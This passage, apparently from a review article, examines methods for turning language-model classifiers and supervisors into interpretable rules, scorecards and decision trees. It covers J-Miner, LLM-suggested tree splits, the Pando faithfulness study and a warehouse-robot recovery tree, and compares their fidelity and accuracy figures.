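where $\pi_1(v)$ is the share of texts labeled spam, say, whose sets contain the word $v$, and $\pi_0(v)$ is the share among the other texts. If "click" is in 80% of the spam sets and 10% of the others, the score is 0.7. A rule with this single condition can reach a fidelity of at most $(1 + \Delta)/2$, or 85%, averaged over the two classes. Scoring words one at a time could select several that carry the same information. With two conditions, though, J-Miner's average fidelity was 81.1%, only a point below that of pairs chosen by exhaustive search.

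The final rule is either a logical expression with at most five conditions or a scorecard that adds or subtracts points for each of the 16. The table compares both with a scorecard based on 16 words that appear in the texts.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Five conditions: fidelity | Five conditions: accuracy | Scorecard: fidelity | Scorecard: accuracy | Actual words: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
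| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Short-text sentiment | 90.5% | 81.8% | 80.7% | 84.3% | 80.8% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 95.3% | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 69.8% |
| Toxic comments | 85.5% | 89.5% | 84.3% | 90.5% | 84.3% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 66.3% |

On average, the scorecard agreed with the classifier on 88.8% of texts, the five-condition rule on 86.0% and the actual words on 71.7%. The scorecard also repeated 66% of the classifier's 281 mistakes, so an auditor using it would miss about a third of them. When Gao and colleagues refitted its points to the true labels, it still repeated 64% of the mistakes and agreed with the classifier on an average of 88.7% of texts. Using the classifier's labels to set the points therefore made almost no difference.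 Most of the copying came from the conditions, which J-Miner had extracted from the classifier and chosen using its labels.

These rules are short, but nobody can apply them just by reading a text, because checking a condition requires running the language model. When a condition holds, the word that names it appears in the text only about 10% of the time. For example, the condition "amazing" holds in "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" because of the word "soooo".

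Gao and colleagues also tested whether the words that trigger the scorecard's conditions affect the classifier. In each text, they deleted the words that had triggered the condition contributing most to the scorecard's answer. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction in 61% of texts, averaged over the six tasks, compared with 48% when they deleted random words. This is evidence of a fairly loose connection between the scorecard's conditions and the words that affect the classifier.

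They trained a smaller network to predict the 16 conditions from the text, so that the scorecards could run without the original classifier. Fidelity rose to 91.1%, and to 93.3% when the network was also trained on the classifier's probabilities. But this second version predicted the conditions less accurately than the first, and got all 16 right for only 17% of texts. Its predicted conditions evidently carry information about the classifier's output that the real ones lack. An auditor who chose the version with higher fidelity would therefore get less accurate explanations.

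*LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest words. A Tsetlin machine learns rules that require certain words to be present or absent, and the rules vote on the class. GPT-4o proposed reasons for each class, such as "positive due to plot", and wrote 200 texts for each reason. One Tsetlin machine learned which words go with which reason. A second then trained on real texts and their true labels, with the matching words added as extra features.

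On single sentences from film reviews, the second machine was 85.2% accurate, compared with 75.6% for an ordinary Tsetlin machine and 94.0% for BERT. Scores rose on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 9.8 points. However, the comparison figures come from earlier papers, and no experiment isolates the effect of the language model's texts. The added words can also mislead a reader. In one published example, the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" gains the features "immune", "suppression" and "evasion", because the first machine cannot represent "no".

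### When the language model writes the rules

Qiu and colleagues propose a tree-building method in which the language model suggests splits instead of labeling patients. It gets the names and descriptions of the features and returns 10 or 15 conditions, such as "glucose below 140", each with a confidence score. A program then builds a tree at most three or four questions deep. At each split, it chooses, from the conditions with the highest confidence scores, the one that best separates the few labeled cases. It tries conditions with lower scores only if none of these helps.

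Finally, the language model reads the conditions that lead to each leaf and gives a probability for each class. If a class other than the leaf's current label gets a probability above 0.7, it becomes the new label. This method would appeal to a hospital because it sends no patient records to the language model.

With two labeled cases per class, these trees averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight datasets, compared with 63.7% for CART trees, which learned from the labeled cases alone. The best competing method in the main comparison, in which a language model designs features for a linear formula, averaged 70.1%. TabPFN, a pretrained black box for tabular data, came much closer, at 74.8%. The table shows the results with more labeled cases.

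| Dataset | Labeled cases | Tree from the language model's conditions | CART | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 | 76.4% | 54.6% | 61.8% |
| Diabetes | 32 | 77.0% | 68.6% | 74.8% |
| Nursery-school applications | 6 | 76.2% | 60.2% | 55.8% |
| Nursery-school applications | 48 | 84.0% | 80.1% | 85.5% |
| Spam | 4 | 81.1% | 72.3% | 79.0% |
| Spam | 32 | 84.3% | 75.7% | 83.5% |

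The language model helps most when there are hardly any labels. By 32 to 48 labels, an ordinary logistic regression has nearly or fully caught up, and the doctor has 100. On the diabetes data, going from eight labels to 32 did not change the tree's accuracy, which was 77.0% in all ten runs at each size. The published example of a diabetes tree tests only whether glucose is below 125. The diabetes dataset and several of the others are old and public, so the language model may have seen them in training.

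Qiu and colleagues warn that the rules may be wrong if the language model lacks background knowledge of the subject, and that the tree inherits the model's biases. They also prove an upper limit on the tree's error, but with four labeled cases that limit is well above 100%.

Fidelity has no obvious meaning for such a tree, because the language model gives no answers for individual patients. An auditor could have the model label 200 patients and compare the tree's predictions with those labels, which would show whether the conditions it writes match the way it classifies. Qiu and colleagues measured only accuracy, which is what the doctor needs. Without the comparison, the tree is poor evidence of how the language model would diagnose patients, because a model may not follow the rules it states.

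Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built models that do this by training 720 language models to follow random decision trees that use one to four of ten features. Some of the models also learned to explain their answers with the true rule, and others with a false rule based on different features. A separate language model wrote a rule based on ten inputs and a trained model's answers to them, and another applied that rule to 90 more inputs. Adding true explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 73% to 82%, while adding false ones lowered it from 75% to 73%.

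Even without misleading explanations, a known rule was hard to recover from ten answers. The table covers the models that had not learned to explain themselves. F1 here compares the features named in the written rule with the true ones.

| Depth of the true tree | Correct predictions | F1 for finding the right features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 44.5% |
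| 4 | 57.2% | 34.0% |

A tree four questions deep has 16 leaves, so ten queries leave at least six of them without an example. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers did only slightly better, at 58.2%. So the main problem was too few answers, and a better rule writer would not have helped much.

### A tree that takes over from its supervisor

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) trained a decision tree while the language model was running. A robot in a simulated warehouse tends to freeze when something blocks its planned route. Every two seconds, a supervisor reads a report on the situation and chooses one of six actions, such as planning a new route, waiting, calling a human or carrying on.

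At first, the language model makes all these decisions, and its answers become rules. A rule usually starts with three conditions. For example, the robot should plan a new route if it isn't already waiting on purpose, has been stopped for at least four seconds and has a fixed obstacle ahead. Once the model has given that answer in two separate episodes, the tree handles such reports without the model.

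If the model's answer to a report differs from the answer given by the rule that covers it, the program splits the rule at the first feature on which the old and new reports differ. Suppose the robot again stops at a fixed obstacle, but this time there is no other route and the model's answer is to call a human. The program then splits the rule on whether another route exists.

The program consults the model only when no trusted rule applies, so this check cannot catch a trusted rule that the model would contradict. Ceder and colleagues therefore also replay each episode in the simulator with one action removed. The program retires a rule if ten of its actions turn out to have been unnecessary or harmful and almost none were needed.

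After 200 training layouts, the tree ran without the language model on 20 new layouts where the robot would otherwise freeze. It answered 99% of the reports. Three such trees ended 55 of 60 runs correctly, compared with 49 of 60 for the language model alone and 18 of 20 for hand-written rules. The tree may have beaten the language model partly because it was faster. Its decisions took effect within one control cycle, while the language model's took about eight. The tree's similar score to the hand-written rules is less surprising because the researchers gave it features with mostly the same thresholds as those rules.

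The 99% figure is the share of reports that at least one rule covered. Ceder and colleagues do not report how often the tree and the language model would choose the same action, so the tree's fidelity is unknown.

The main failure involved pedestrians. The language model's first answer was to wait for anyone on the route, which nearly always seemed to work because people walk on anyway. Without the replays, trees waited about 500 times over the 200 layouts, compared with 148 for the hand-written rules, and some runs ended before the robot reached its goal. The replays exposed the flaw in this rule within six episodes. Even so, only 41% of the final method's interventions were needed, compared with 67% for the hand-written rules. In a separate test with repeated layouts, the tree sometimes learned from the language model a rule that the program had already retired.

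### Do the earlier findings still hold?

A weak labeler is still a danger. On the breast-cancer data, pseudo-labels from any of the four language models would have been nearly useless. A language model could also mislabel whole groups of similar patients, for instance if its training text describes heart disease mainly in men.

None of these five studies compares a tree trained on the 100 diagnoses with one trained on those plus 900 diagnoses from a language model, the comparison that would help the doctor most. They also don't test whether a language model's stated confidence is calibrated well enough to weight its labels.

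These studies add little about which inputs to query. J-Miner fits its rules only to real texts. A language model might invent patient records with consistent features, avoiding impossible combinations such as the pregnant men that TREPAN can produce, but they don't test whether such records would make a student more faithful. Zhong and colleagues chose their queries at random and left the choice of informative ones to future work.

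J-Miner limits the number of conditions in advance and the tree-building method limits the depth, so additional labels can't make the student much longer. But these limits also reduce fidelity. For example, expanding the sarcasm scorecard from 16 conditions to 64 would increase its fidelity from 75.0% to 82.8%. The warehouse tree has no such limit and grew to about 30 rules with the replays, compared with 8 when it was trained on the language model's answers alone.

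The studies also don't report whether a second run would produce the same rules, and they don't test the rules on human readers. A reader test would be especially useful for J-Miner because its conditions look like ordinary words but describe a network's internal state.
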